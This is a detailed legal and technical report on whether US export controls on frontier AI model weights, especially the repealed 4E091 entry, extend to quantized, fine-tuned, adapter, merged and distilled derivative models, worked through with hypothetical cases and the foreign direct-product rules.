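# Whether Fine-Tuned, Distilled or Quantized AI Models Inherit Export Controls on the Weights They Came From

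## How one AI model is made from another, and what an export control covers

An export control is a rule that requires a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave its territory or pass from one foreign country to another. States have long controlled nuclear equipment, machine tools and computer chips this way. In January 2025 the United States added the *weights* of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's code can run the model.

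Weights are much easier to alter than machine tools. Anyone who has them can shrink them, train them further or blend them with other weights, usually at a small part of the original cost, and the result may do nearly everything the original did. Developers can also train a new model on text generated by an older one without having the older model's weights. The models made by altering a *parent* model's weights or training on its outputs are its *derivatives*, and *inheritance* is the rule that a control on the parent also applies to them. Without inheritance, an exporter could escape the control by changing the file slightly, but unlimited inheritance would extend it to every model that had ever learned something from a controlled one.

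### Weights and training operations

An AI model is a program that runs a fixed arrangement of mathematical operations, called its architecture, on whatever the user enters. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those operations, and the program's output is meaningless until training has set them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US rule issued that January, put the control on weights because architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. The Bureau, the Commerce Department office that runs US controls on civilian goods with possible military use, also argued that a person with the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. It added that weights are so easy to copy that nobody could do much to stop their spread after a single diversion.

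The rule measured models by *training operations*, the number of arithmetic steps used in training. Its technical notes show how to count them for a single simple layer with N weights. Running one piece of data through the layer takes about 2N operations, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6ND. As a rough estimate, training a model with one trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26, operations. The count includes both the first long training run and later training, but not data collection.

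### Ways to make one model from another

*Quantization* stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, so a trillion weights take up about two terabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up about half a terabyte, and the model runs on cheaper hardware. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the conversion program divides the weights into small groups, picks a scale for each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest of the sixteen steps on that scale. The model usually loses little accuracy at 4 bits and more below that. Quantization involves little or no training. *Pruning* also makes a model smaller, by deleting the weights, or whole blocks of them, that contribute least to its answers, often followed by brief retraining to recover lost accuracy. Both methods require the parent model's weights.

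*Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from the parent's weights instead of from random numbers. The training procedure adjusts the weights until the model handles new examples well, such as medical records or computer code. The same method can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which is one reason the Bureau worried about who holds weights. Fine-tuning normally requires the weights too, but a developer can fine-tune the model on a customer's behalf and let the customer use the result over the internet, so the customer has no weights file to send anywhere. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces security conditions for approved data centres that allow for this by mentioning an interface "such as for inference or fine-tuning" (inference means running a finished model).

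An *adapter* is a small separate file that changes how a parent behaves without changing the parent's own weights. In the common version, low-rank adaptation, the maker keeps the parent's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers. Suppose one block of the parent is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter stores two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1 percent of the block. Their product has the same shape as the block, and the program adds it to the parent's weights at run time. The maker needs the parent's weights during training because every example has to run through the whole model, but the finished file contains none of them and works only with a copy of the parent.

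*Merging* computes new weights from those of two or more models with the same architecture. The simplest method is to average them, so that each new weight is *a* times the corresponding weight in one model plus 1 − *a* times that in the other. Merging tends to work best when the models share an ancestor, as two fine-tuned versions of one parent do. The maker needs the weights of every model being merged, but merging requires no training. A merge can combine a controlled parent and an uncontrolled one in any proportion.

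In *distillation*, the maker collects the outputs of one model, the *teacher*, and trains another, the *student*, to produce similar ones. In the fuller form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Anyone with the teacher's weights can obtain these probabilities, but an outsider can get them only if the teacher's interface reveals them. In the simpler form, the student learns from the teacher's text alone. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and it need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Its maker needs access only to the teacher's outputs, through a customer account or a collection of text that somebody else gathered.

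A person who quantizes, prunes, merges or fine-tunes a model at home, or trains an adapter for it, must have received the weights from someone, lawfully or not, so a control on weights had a chance to stop that transfer. Distillation can start without any transfer of weights. The January 2025 rule deliberately left that route open. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the rule placed no new restrictions on access through applications and programming interfaces, because it wanted foreign customers to keep the benefits of the models.

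### The parts of an export control

US controls on civilian items with possible military use are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their core is the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code. The January 2025 rule added code 4E091, for the weights of closed models (models whose developers have not released the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Whether an exporter needs a license for a listed item usually depends on the destination and the recipient. For 4E091, a license was required worldwide, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 other countries and territories if they met security conditions.

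The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in its text of August 2026, defines "export" to include any transmission out of the United States and the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a *reexport*, and handing it to a new user within the same foreign country is a *transfer*. If a French firm lawfully receives a controlled model, sending the file to a client in Brazil is a reexport, and passing it to another firm in Lyon is a transfer. Either may need American permission even though no American takes part. Whether the same rules still apply if the firm quantizes the file before sending it is a question of inheritance.

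The EAR separate jurisdiction from licensing. An item is "subject to the EAR" when the Bureau has authority over it. That covers everything physically in the United States and all items of US origin wherever they are. It also covers some foreign-made items, namely those with enough controlled US content and those that US technology or software helped to make, directly or through a foreign plant (the direct-product rules). An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list are labeled EAR99, and most of them need a license only for particular destinations, users or uses. When the Bureau extended its authority to certain model weights produced abroad, it cautioned that a license is "not necessarily required" just because jurisdiction exists.

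Conversely, a model trained abroad with 10^27 operations, on equipment with no American connection, would match the description in 4E091 but still be outside the Bureau's jurisdiction. A derivative could therefore inherit two separate things from its parent, American jurisdiction and a place on the control list. A legal rule may pass on one without the other, and much confusion about derived models comes from treating them as the same.

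Publication usually removes an item from the EAR's jurisdiction. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a website open to all. Model weights that a developer posts for free download would ordinarily qualify. The definition does not depend on who releases the item, but it is unclear whether weights posted by a thief would count. Some published items remain subject to the EAR, including some encryption software and files that a machine tool can read to make a firearm. Congress and the Bureau could presumably narrow the exclusion for model weights in the same way, though the January 2025 rule left published weights uncontrolled.

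If a company publishes a million of its chatbot's answers on the web, those answers are then free of export controls, but the model's weights remain unpublished.

The current status of the January 2025 rule is unclear. AGORA marks it "now defunct", but the text of the EAR current to August 17, 2026, still includes the paragraph that extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made model weights, with a note that names fine-tuning and quantization. Whether or not the rule is still in force, it is the only published one that deals with weights and their derivatives in detail.

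### Control by characteristics and control by origin

An export control can define an item by what it is or can do, or by where it came from. The US entry for advanced chips defines them by performance. It covers integrated circuits whose "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed, is 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips that pack enough performance into a small area. An engineer can tell from the specifications whether a chip is covered, without knowing who designed it. The phrase "all U.S. origin items wherever located" instead defines items by where they came from. Under it, two identical objects can differ in status because one came from Ohio and the other from Osaka, and inspecting them would not show which came from where.

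If a control depends only on a model's present characteristics, it does not matter whether the model was derived from a controlled one. Suppose a law covered every model that scored above a threshold on tests of weapons knowledge. The authority would test the derivative itself. A fine-tuned copy that still scored above the threshold would be covered, and a badly pruned copy that scored below it would not. If a control instead depends on a model's origin, coverage depends on descent, and someone has to decide how many alterations a model can go through before the control stops applying.

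Entry 4E091 controls model weights by the number of operations used in training, which is a fact about a model's history and not one of its characteristics. The number cannot be determined from the model's file, and two models with the same abilities may have very different counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the measure as a "reasonable proxy" for performance because, for a given architecture, models trained with more operations generally perform better, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared. The proxy is reasonable for a model trained from scratch, but applying it to a derivative requires a further rule about whose operations count. A quantized copy has had almost no training of its own, so its count is either close to zero or equal to its parent's, depending on that rule. A student trained on a strong teacher's answers may perform better than its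 own count would suggest.

### Eight cases

This report tests the legal rules on the following hypothetical models, assuming that a control like 4E091 is in force and covers the parent model, P.

| Model | How its maker produced it | What the maker needed |
|---|---|---|
| P | A US developer trained it with 3×10^26 operations and keeps the weights closed | Chips, data and staff |
| Q | Quantization of P to 4 bits | P's weights |
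| F | Fine-tuning of P abroad, with 10^24 operations | P's weights |
| A | Training of an adapter for P; the adapter file travels alone | P's weights during training |
| B | A foreign company built a software product and put Q inside it | A copy of Q |
| S | A foreign company trained a student with 2×10^25 operations, 30 percent of them on unpublished text written by P | Access to P's outputs |
| S2 | Another company trained a student in the same way on S's outputs | Access to S's outputs |
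| W | A company trained it on web text that happens to contain some of P's outputs | A copy of the web |

The example uses a closed parent, P, because a published one would have no control for its derivatives to inherit. P's training took three times as many operations as the threshold in 4E091, so it is clearly controlled. F adds 10^24 operations, one three-hundredth of P's count. That is still a substantial amount of training, equivalent to about 170 billion tokens of new text for a parent with a trillion weights.

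S is the hard case. Its own training took 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so counting only those, it falls outside the entry. If the law added P's operations, S would be far over the threshold. Training on text from P accounts for 6×10^24 operations. A student with 100 billion weights would have to train on ten trillion tokens to reach that figure, if it used each token once, so S's maker copied P deliberately. S2's maker may have deliberately copied S without knowing that P exists. W's maker only collected web pages and probably could not tell which of them P wrote. The same will be true of nearly anyone who trains a model on recent web text.

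## Fine-tuned and quantized copies of controlled weights

If a control on P stops at its quantized and fine-tuned copies, an exporter can escape it in an afternoon.

### What an altered copy costs and what it keeps

The January 2025 rule's formula for counting operations gives a rough estimate of how much computation quantization and fine-tuning take. Suppose P has a trillion weights. Some quantization programs run sample text through the parent before deciding how to round. For 128 samples of 2,048 tokens, at 2N operations per token, that takes about 5×10^17 operations, which a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second could finish in under ten minutes. An ordinary fine-tuning job might go through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each three times. At 6N operations per token, that takes about 1.8×10^20 operations, which 64 of those chips could finish in an afternoon, even at a fraction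 of their top speed. P's original training took more than a million times as many operations as this fine-tuning job. F, at 10^24 operations, took about 5,500 times as many.

How much of P's ability survives depends largely on how far the alteration moves the weights. For quantization, that distance can be roughly estimated. If the weights in a group of 128 follow a bell curve around zero, the largest will usually be about 2.8 times the typical size. The sixteen values of a 4-bit scale must then cover the range from −2.8 to 2.8 times the typical size, which puts them 0.37 apart, and rounding to the nearest one moves a weight by about a tenth of the typical size. At 2 bits, only four values cover the same range, and rounding moves a weight by more than half the typical size. Dividing the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared weights puts quantization and pruning on one scale.

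| Alteration | Error as a share of the weights' total squared size |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.004% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 1.2% |
| Deleting the smallest half of the weights | 7% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 29% |

The figures assume an idealized bell curve, and error in the weights is not the same as lost ability. Good conversion programs choose better scales and keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision, and brief retraining after pruning recovers some of the loss. But the order of the figures fits the usual pattern of small losses at 4 bits and larger ones below that.

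Fine-tuning has no comparable formula. A short run on examples close to what the parent already handles changes the weights slightly and preserves most other abilities, which is why people fine-tune instead of training from scratch. A long run on narrow material can damage skills that the examples don't exercise. F might be better than P at chemistry and worse at French. A control on what models can do would have to account for such changes, but 4E091 did not.

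### The end of the January 2025 rule

The rule that created 4E091 is no longer in force. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. It did not change the regulations, so the rule's text was still in them in August 2026.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to look into this. The office decided on May 12, 2026, that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce had not sent the order to Congress. The office found nothing to review in the planned rescission because Commerce had not yet taken the formal steps to rescind the rule. The law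 firm Pillsbury concluded that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect and advised exporters of advanced chips and model weights to keep checking their transactions against it.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the government planned to formally rescind the 2025 rule by the end of its fiscal year in September. The rescission came about seven weeks late, in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The interim rule also removed 4E091; § 734.9(l), which extended American authority to certain weights produced abroad; and the license exception for companies in trusted countries. It took effect before the agency had considered public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access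 to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The replacement is about chips. Its main new control requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries remote use of more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold. In its announcement, BIS (2026) discussed remote access to chips and servers but did not mention model weights. Closed weights presumably have no entry of their own on the control list, as before 2025, though the general restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply.

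Liability for exports made while the rule was formally in effect is less clear. Pillsbury pointed out in May 2026 that the government has five years to bring an export control case, and that General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item knowing that someone exported it unlawfully, could complicate matters further. So a company that sent P's weights abroad without a license in August 2025 might in theory still face a penalty, although it could reply that the government had announced it would not enforce the requirement. A case seems unlikely, but if one came, someone would have to decide whether a quantized copy made from the unlawfully exported file was the same item.

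4E091 has been repealed, but it remains the most detailed attempt to write an export control that still applies to model weights after they are modified. Anyone who drafts another will probably start from it.

### The threshold and Technical Notes 1 and 2

The entry was a single line covering "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Numbered notes below it defined "parameters" and "operations" and set out the exemptions.

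The Bureau of Industry and Security put the threshold at 10^26 because models below that figure were already stored all over the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have achieved little. It expected the next generation, at 10^26 and above, to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. Applications to send these weights outside the trusted countries faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

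Technical Note 1 defined parameters as any value learned during training, such as weights, which multiply inputs, and biases, which are added to a sum. It set no minimum quantity, so an exporter presumably could not have avoided the entry by splitting P's weights into ten files and sending them separately. The definition did not cover the architecture or the code, because they are not learned during training.

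Technical Note 2 covered fine-tuned copies by counting "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning the pre-trained model" along with the original training run. F's count is therefore 3×10^26 plus 10^24, or 3.01×10^26, which is over the threshold. If the note had counted only the training done by F's own maker, F would have been at 1 percent of the threshold, and fine-tuned copies of other frontier models would have escaped control in the same way.

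The note's words cover all the steps in a model's training, no matter who performed them. F's maker might object that the note only required a developer to include its own later training when adding up its own model. That is a possible reading of a note about counting, and the Bureau may well have had mainly such developers in mind. But it would oddly let a developer avoid the entry by hiring another company to do the last day of training.

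Under Technical Note 2, the count can only go up. If someone fine-tunes F into a third model, and someone else fine-tunes that one, each new model carries the total of everything before it, so P's operations still count in full no matter how much training or how many generations follow. A closed parent trained with 9.95×10^25 operations was just outside the entry, but fine-tuning it with 10^24 more, about 1 percent, brought the total to 1.005×10^26 and put the derivative inside. Small changes can have this effect near any numerical threshold, but the problem is a bit worse here because the added training may have changed the model's dangerous abilities a great deal or not at all.

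Whether the United States had authority over F, which its maker trained abroad, depended mainly on the equipment that produced the weights.

The same rule was more lenient about fine-tuning in its conditions for operators of approved data centers. They could not train a 4E091 model outside the trusted countries without permission, but they could fine-tune one there if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the original model's training operations. For P, the limit would have been 7.5×10^25 operations, enough to train a trillion weights on 12.5 trillion tokens, which is a very large run. The condition did not specify whether successive runs counted together. An operator who fine-tuned P four times at 20 percent each would have used 80 percent as many operations as P's original training without exceeding the limit in any single run.

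This permission allowed the work but did not take the result off the control list. A model fine-tuned under it kept P's count, and a separate condition required the operator to store the weights in trusted countries, or in secure facilities elsewhere that companies from those countries owned or ran, excluding China and the other arms-embargoed countries. I think this is the better of the two designs, because a legal regime can let customers adapt a model quite freely if the adapted copies stay under the same conditions as the original.

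### Models weaker than the best published one

Note 2 to the entry, which was easily confused with the separate Technical Note 2, exempted closed models that were supposedly no better than what anyone could download. The exporter had to find the most advanced published model, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train a model that good. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt. The exporter could rely on Bureau guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the Bureau for a ruling.

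The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was freely available. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, so the exemption initially covered no models beyond those already below the threshold. It would have covered more as published models improved. If matching the best published model took 2×10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5×10^26 would be exempt but P would not. If it took 4×10^26, P, Q and F would also be exempt.

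The figure could rise but not fall. To give exporters certainty, the note provided that it should not decrease with algorithmic improvements. Training methods become more efficient, so matching a given model takes fewer operations over time, and without this provision the exemption would have shrunk too. A company might have found that a model it exported freely in March needed a license in June because somebody had published a better algorithm.

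The Bureau described the exempt models as "less powerful" than the best published one, but the note measured operations, which don't always match ability. The Bureau itself observed that developers of closed models had private methods that got more ability out of the same amount of computing. A closed model trained with such methods could use fewer operations than the benchmark figure and still be stronger than anything published, and it would have been exempt. Conversely, if someone pruned P so badly that a free model beat it on every test, its count would still be 3×10^26, so it would have stayed under control until the benchmark figure passed that number. A test of the copy's actual abilities would avoid both mistakes, but it would have to be run on every copy whose status someone disputes.

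### Derivatives of published models

Note 1 confirmed that 4E091 did not cover published models. It then addressed closed models derived from published ones. The Bureau wanted people to be able to adapt open models for useful work with "a relatively small amount" of further training. But without a limit on that training, a developer could have taken a strong published model, trained it much further in private and exported the result freely.

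The note therefore exempted these derivatives unless the additional training took more than 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. Derivatives of closed parents had no such exemption, so F remained controlled regardless of how much fine-tuning it received.

The phrase "defined in Note 2" is ambiguous because the entry had both a Note 2 and a Technical Note 2. If it meant Note 2, the 25 percent applied to the benchmark figure, the number of operations needed to match the best published model. If it meant Technical Note 2, which defined the word "operations", the 25 percent most naturally applied to the operations used to train the published parent.

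Suppose a published parent took 3×10^26 operations to train, perhaps because its developer used inefficient methods, and the best published model could be matched with 10^26. A company adds 4×10^25 operations and keeps the result closed. On the benchmark reading, the limit is a quarter of 10^26, or 2.5×10^25, which is also the fixed figure, so the company needs a license. On the other reading, the limit is a quarter of 3×10^26, or 7.5×10^25, so the model is exempt. The next table adds two smaller parents, with the other assumptions unchanged.

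| Published parent's operations | Limit, benchmark reading | Limit, parent reading | Status after adding 4×10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | Outside the entry on both readings, since the total is only 8×10^25 |
| 1.2×10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 3×10^25 | Covered on both readings |
| 3×10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 7.5×10^25 | Covered on the benchmark reading, exempt on the parent reading |

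The text favors the benchmark reading. The entry labeled its two sets of notes differently, and Note 1 and Note 2 belonged to the same set. The Bureau's introduction to the rule also used the phrase "defined in Note 2" and, a couple of sentences later, explained that Note 2 was the exemption for weaker models. Three points support the parent reading. The note for weaker models does not really define any operations, while Technical Note 2 does. The data center condition set its 25 percent against the original model's training. The parent reading also fits the stated purpose better, since 4×10^25 operations is only 13 percent of the total used to train the larger parent, which seems relatively small. An exporter with money at stake would have asked the Bureau for a ruling.

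The Bureau's introduction also differed from the entry on the fixed figure, giving 2×10^25 where the entry had 2.5×10^25. A regulation's own text normally prevails over an explanation of it, so the higher figure was the safer one to quote in a dispute. In most cases the difference would not have mattered, because 25 percent of the benchmark figure is at least 2.5×10^25 once the benchmark reaches 10^26. Below that, the difference could decide whether the exemption applied. With a benchmark of 8×10^25, a company that added 2.2×10^25 operations to a published parent of 9×10^25 would have been exempt under the entry but covered according to the introduction.

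Note 1 also left a gap for merged models. Let O be a published model trained with 3×10^26 operations, and let K be a closed model that a company built by training O with 10^26 more. K is over the limit on either reading. Now suppose the company averages the two, taking 99 percent of each weight from K and 1 percent from O. The merged model derives from a published one, and merging takes no training, so the company could claim that it added no operations. The sensible reading is that K's extra 10^26 operations count as additional training used to derive the merged model, since they went into it too. Note 1 did not state this explicitly, but one more sentence would close the gap.

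### Whether the entry covered Q and A

The rule mentioned quantization only in a note to § 734.9(l), the paragraph on weights produced abroad. The note provided that 4E091 included foreign-produced items that someone had trained further, "including through techniques that follow on initial training, such as fine-tuning and quantization". The Bureau explained that a foreign company could not remove its weights from US jurisdiction by doing the later work on equipment the rule did not mention. The note did not cover a model like P, which a US developer trained in the United States, so Q's status depended on 4E091 itself.

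An exporter could make a fair case that 4E091 did not cover Q. The entry covered values "learned during training", and a program computed the numbers in Q's file afterwards by rounding. The exporter could add that the Bureau mentioned quantization elsewhere, so leaving it out of 4E091 must have been deliberate.

I would not expect that argument to succeed.

Each number in Q is a learned value written with fewer digits. The entry depended on how much training the model had received, and rounding does not reduce P's 3×10^26 operations. Developers also commonly train with a 32-bit master copy of the weights and then round it to 16 bits for storage and use. If rounding took the numbers out of the definition, P's own 16-bit file would have been outside the entry, and 4E091 would have covered almost nothing that anyone ships.

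The entry's omission of quantization can also be explained without assuming that the Bureau meant to exclude quantized copies. The note on foreign weights dealt with American authority over models that a company alters abroad on different equipment. That question doesn't arise while Q is on a server in the United States, so there was less reason to mention quantization in the entry. If anything, the note supports coverage, because it shows that the Bureau thought of quantization as a kind of further training. Plain rounding involves no training, but on the Bureau's view, Q would have received "subsequent training" under Technical Note 2 and would have kept P's count for that reason as well. Q was almost certainly covered, though a few words extending the entry to copies at any numerical precision would have removed the doubt.

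A is harder to classify. An adapter's numbers are learned during training, so they met the definition of parameters. But the entry also required them to be parameters *for* a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, so the result depends on which model that is. If it is the adapter alone, training took perhaps 10^20 operations, far below the threshold, and the entry did not cover A. If it is P with the adapter attached, the total is slightly more than P's, and the entry covered A.

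The text gives the second reading some support. A file containing only P's biases would be useless without the other weights, yet the Bureau listed biases as an example of parameters. If such a fragment of P's parameters fell within the entry, A could too, as a fragment of the combined parameters of P and A. But A is useless without P, and anyone who has P already has what the control was meant to keep from them. Requiring a separate license for A would have burdened companies that exchange small files among lawful holders of P, and added little security.

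However, the reason for exempting A cannot be that it is small and sent separately from its parent. Suppose the company subtracts O's weights from K's and sends only the differences abroad. None of the numbers in that file is a weight of K, but the recipient can download O for free, add the differences and get K, apart from tiny rounding errors. A rule that exempted every file that needs a parent to run would allow K to be exported this way.

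A better test is whether the recipient could run a controlled model using the file and whatever is already published. Q is enough by itself, and the differences between K and O are enough when combined with O. A is not enough as long as P stays closed, so it could be exported without a license. Regulators should worry, however, about a recipient who has stolen P, because an adapter that removes P's safeguards or improves its knowledge of weapons would then be valuable. Restrictions on particular end users and end uses suit that case better than an entry on the control list, since the danger comes from who receives the adapter.

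## Models as direct products of controlled technology

F's maker trained it abroad, possibly without any American employees. US export law has long covered some foreign-made goods under the *direct-product rules*, based on the American technology, software or equipment used to make them. If a fine-tuned or distilled model is the direct product of its parent, a control on the parent could apply in the same way to a model made abroad.

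### A limit of one step

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexports and Offshore Transactions*, a guidance page for foreign sellers, defines a direct product as the "immediate product" that comes "directly" from using technology or software. The product can be a physical thing, a process or a service. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a thing, such as a blueprint or a process recipe.

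Suppose a Korean company casts turbine blades by following a recipe from Ohio. The blades are the recipe's direct product, but the engine that another company builds around them is not, and neither is the electricity the engine generates. The words "immediate" and "directly" in the definition of "direct product" limit it to one step. The definition sets no minimum contribution, so the blades qualify even if the recipe adds little to their value.

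The definition of "direct product" does not control anything by itself. Section 734.9 of the EAR contains about a dozen rules that use it, and each specifies the technology, foreign items, and destinations or customers it applies to. Paragraph (h), on advanced chips, is the most similar to the rule the Bureau later wrote for weights. In the April 2026 text, paragraph (h) has two branches.

The technology branch covers an advanced chip, a computer containing one, or the know-how for making either, if it is the direct product of technology or software in any of 27 entries on the control list. The plant branch covers the same items if they come from a foreign factory that is, or has a "major component" that is, the direct product of US technology or software in those entries. If a Japanese company builds an etching machine from listed American technology and sells it to a chipmaker in Taiwan,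 the machine is the direct product of that technology, and the chips are products of the machine. The chips come under American authority only because the plant branch expressly covers products of such equipment.

The "major component" test is easy to meet because it covers any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) its position that any equipment involved in any stage of production is essential. Under the EAR, those stages include inspection and quality assurance. One testing machine built from listed American technology could therefore bring a factory's entire output of advanced chips under the rule.

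In the technology branch, the one-step limit is also weaker than it looks, because that branch starts from technology "subject to the EAR", which need not be American. If engineers in Singapore design an advanced chip with listed American software, the design is subject to the EAR as the software's direct product, because it is also a listed kind of technology. A factory that makes the chip from that design is then using technology subject to the EAR, so the chip is subject to the EAR too. The chain can continue as long as each new product is on the list of triggers. The plant branch starts only from technology or software of US origin, so it does not create this kind of chain.

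Two other rules in the section expressly add a further step, covering certain chip-making machines that merely contain a chip from a factory whose equipment is the direct product of listed US technology.

### Product scope, destination scope and the Huawei rule

Each rule has a product scope, which describes the foreign item and how it was made, and a destination or end-user scope, which describes where or to whom it is going. An item must meet both. Rules with a broader product scope generally have a narrower destination or end-user scope. Most rules also require "knowledge" of the destination, which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that the item is going there.

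| Rule in § 734.9 | Foreign items it can cover | Destination or customer |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Items under national security controls | Countries on three lists of concern |
| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any item | Companies marked with the footnote |
| Russia and Belarus | Any item on the control list, plus two further lists | Russia, Belarus, occupied Crimea |
| Advanced computing, since January 2025 | Advanced chips, computers containing them, related know-how | Worldwide |
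| Model weights, January 2025 | Weights in 4E091 | Worldwide |

The footnote 1 rule dates from 2020 and targeted Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List, its register of companies that need special licenses, in 2019. Foreign factories could still make chips for Huawei because the older rule did not cover most phone chips, which were not under national security controls. The 2020 rule dropped that limit on the kind of item but applied only to sales involving companies marked with footnote 1 on the list. *General Prohibition No. 3*, the Bureau's guidance from that year, gave sellers four questions, starting with whether they knew that the item would go into something a marked company had ordered. If the answer to all four was yes, the sale needed an American license. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced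 chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020 and stopped shipping to it that September, although TSMC's factories were outside the United States.

The advanced computing rule shows how easily the destination scope can grow. It originally covered chips going to China or Macau. By November 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extended it to several lists of countries of concern and to companies headquartered in some of them, wherever they operated. Two months later, the Bureau replaced the lists with "worldwide". The chips and the production test stayed essentially the same, but far more transactions needed checking.

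### The equipment test for weights

Paragraph (l), which the Bureau added for weights in January 2025, had only a plant branch. It covered weights that met 4E091 and were produced by a plant outside the United States or by a major component of one. The plant or component had to be subject to the EAR and fall within one of nine entries for advanced chips, computers and related equipment. In effect, the data center was the plant and its chips and servers were the major components. The rule was unnecessary for weights trained on rented servers inside the United States, because American authority already covers everything physically in the country.

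The Bureau of Industry and Security used equipment as the trigger because it considered training above 10^26 operations impossible without advanced chips, and because it had found that many foreign developers used chips that were direct products of US technology. Unlike the chip rule, paragraph (l) did not require the equipment to be a direct product. The equipment only had to be subject to the EAR, though foreign-made chips usually met that condition through the chip rule. Control could therefore extend from American technology to a machine, then to a chip, and then to a model. Even a chip designed and made in China could be subject to the EAR if its factory used one suitable machine.

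The broad meaning of "major component" carried over too. A foreign laboratory might train a model on 20,000 chips with no American connection and use one rack of listed chips to test it before release. On the Bureau's reading of production, that rack would have been essential equipment, and the weights would arguably have been under American jurisdiction. A court might not accept this, since testing does not change a model's weights, but the laboratory would have found little support in the text.

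Paragraph (l) applied to weights destined for any location worldwide. It dropped the knowledge requirement, which would have had no purpose without a limit on destination.

Paragraph (l) had no technology branch, so using P's weights or answers to make a model did not by itself trigger it. The Bureau did not explain the omission, but a technology branch would have added little for the models the Bureau had most in mind, which were large ones trained from scratch. A calculation shows why an equipment test works for those models but fails for derivatives. A chip with a total processing performance below 1,600 falls outside the performance thresholds in the main chip entry regardless of its size. Total processing performance is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, such a chip can perform up to about 10^14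 operations a second. The next table shows how long 4,000 of these chips would need at full speed.

| Training job | Operations | Time on 4,000 unlisted chips |
|---|---|---|
| P, from scratch | 3×10^26 | Almost 24 years |
| S | 2×10^25 | 19 months |
| F's fine-tuning | 10^24 | 29 days |

Chips run at a fraction of their top speed in real training, so actual times would be perhaps three times longer. At that speed, nobody could train P this way, a determined company might manage S with more chips, and F would take a few months. An ordinary fine-tuning job of 1.8×10^20 operations would take 64 such chips about eight hours.

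The Bureau closed part of this gap for weights first trained abroad. A model that a company in Dubai trained on listed chips and then fine-tuned on unlisted ones stayed under American authority, because the note on fine-tuning and quantization covered the later work. But paragraph (l) applied only to plants outside the United States, and P came from a plant inside it. Oddly, the paragraph therefore clearly covered the Dubai model but not F, which was made on the same unlisted chips from an American parent.

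### Whether F is a direct product of P

The ordinary definition fits F well if P's weights count as technology or software. The control list supports treating them as technology. The Bureau put weights in group E, which covers technology, and a condition in the entry uses the word "technology" for them.

F is also an immediate product. The training program loads P's numbers, adjusts them and saves the result as F, with no other finished product in between. This is true even if F's maker also used its own data, its own chips and months of its engineers' time, because the definition does not require the controlled technology to be the only input, or even the main one.

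A better defense is that F is just P with slightly different numbers, not a new product. But a maker who argues this concedes that F is still a US-origin item, and US authority over such items applies anywhere in the world. If F is a new product, it came directly from P. Both answers connect F to P, but in most cases only the first would have given regulators authority over F, because paragraph (l) did not cover things made with P. The rule on foreign technology mixed with American technology might also have covered F, but it depends on the American share of the value.

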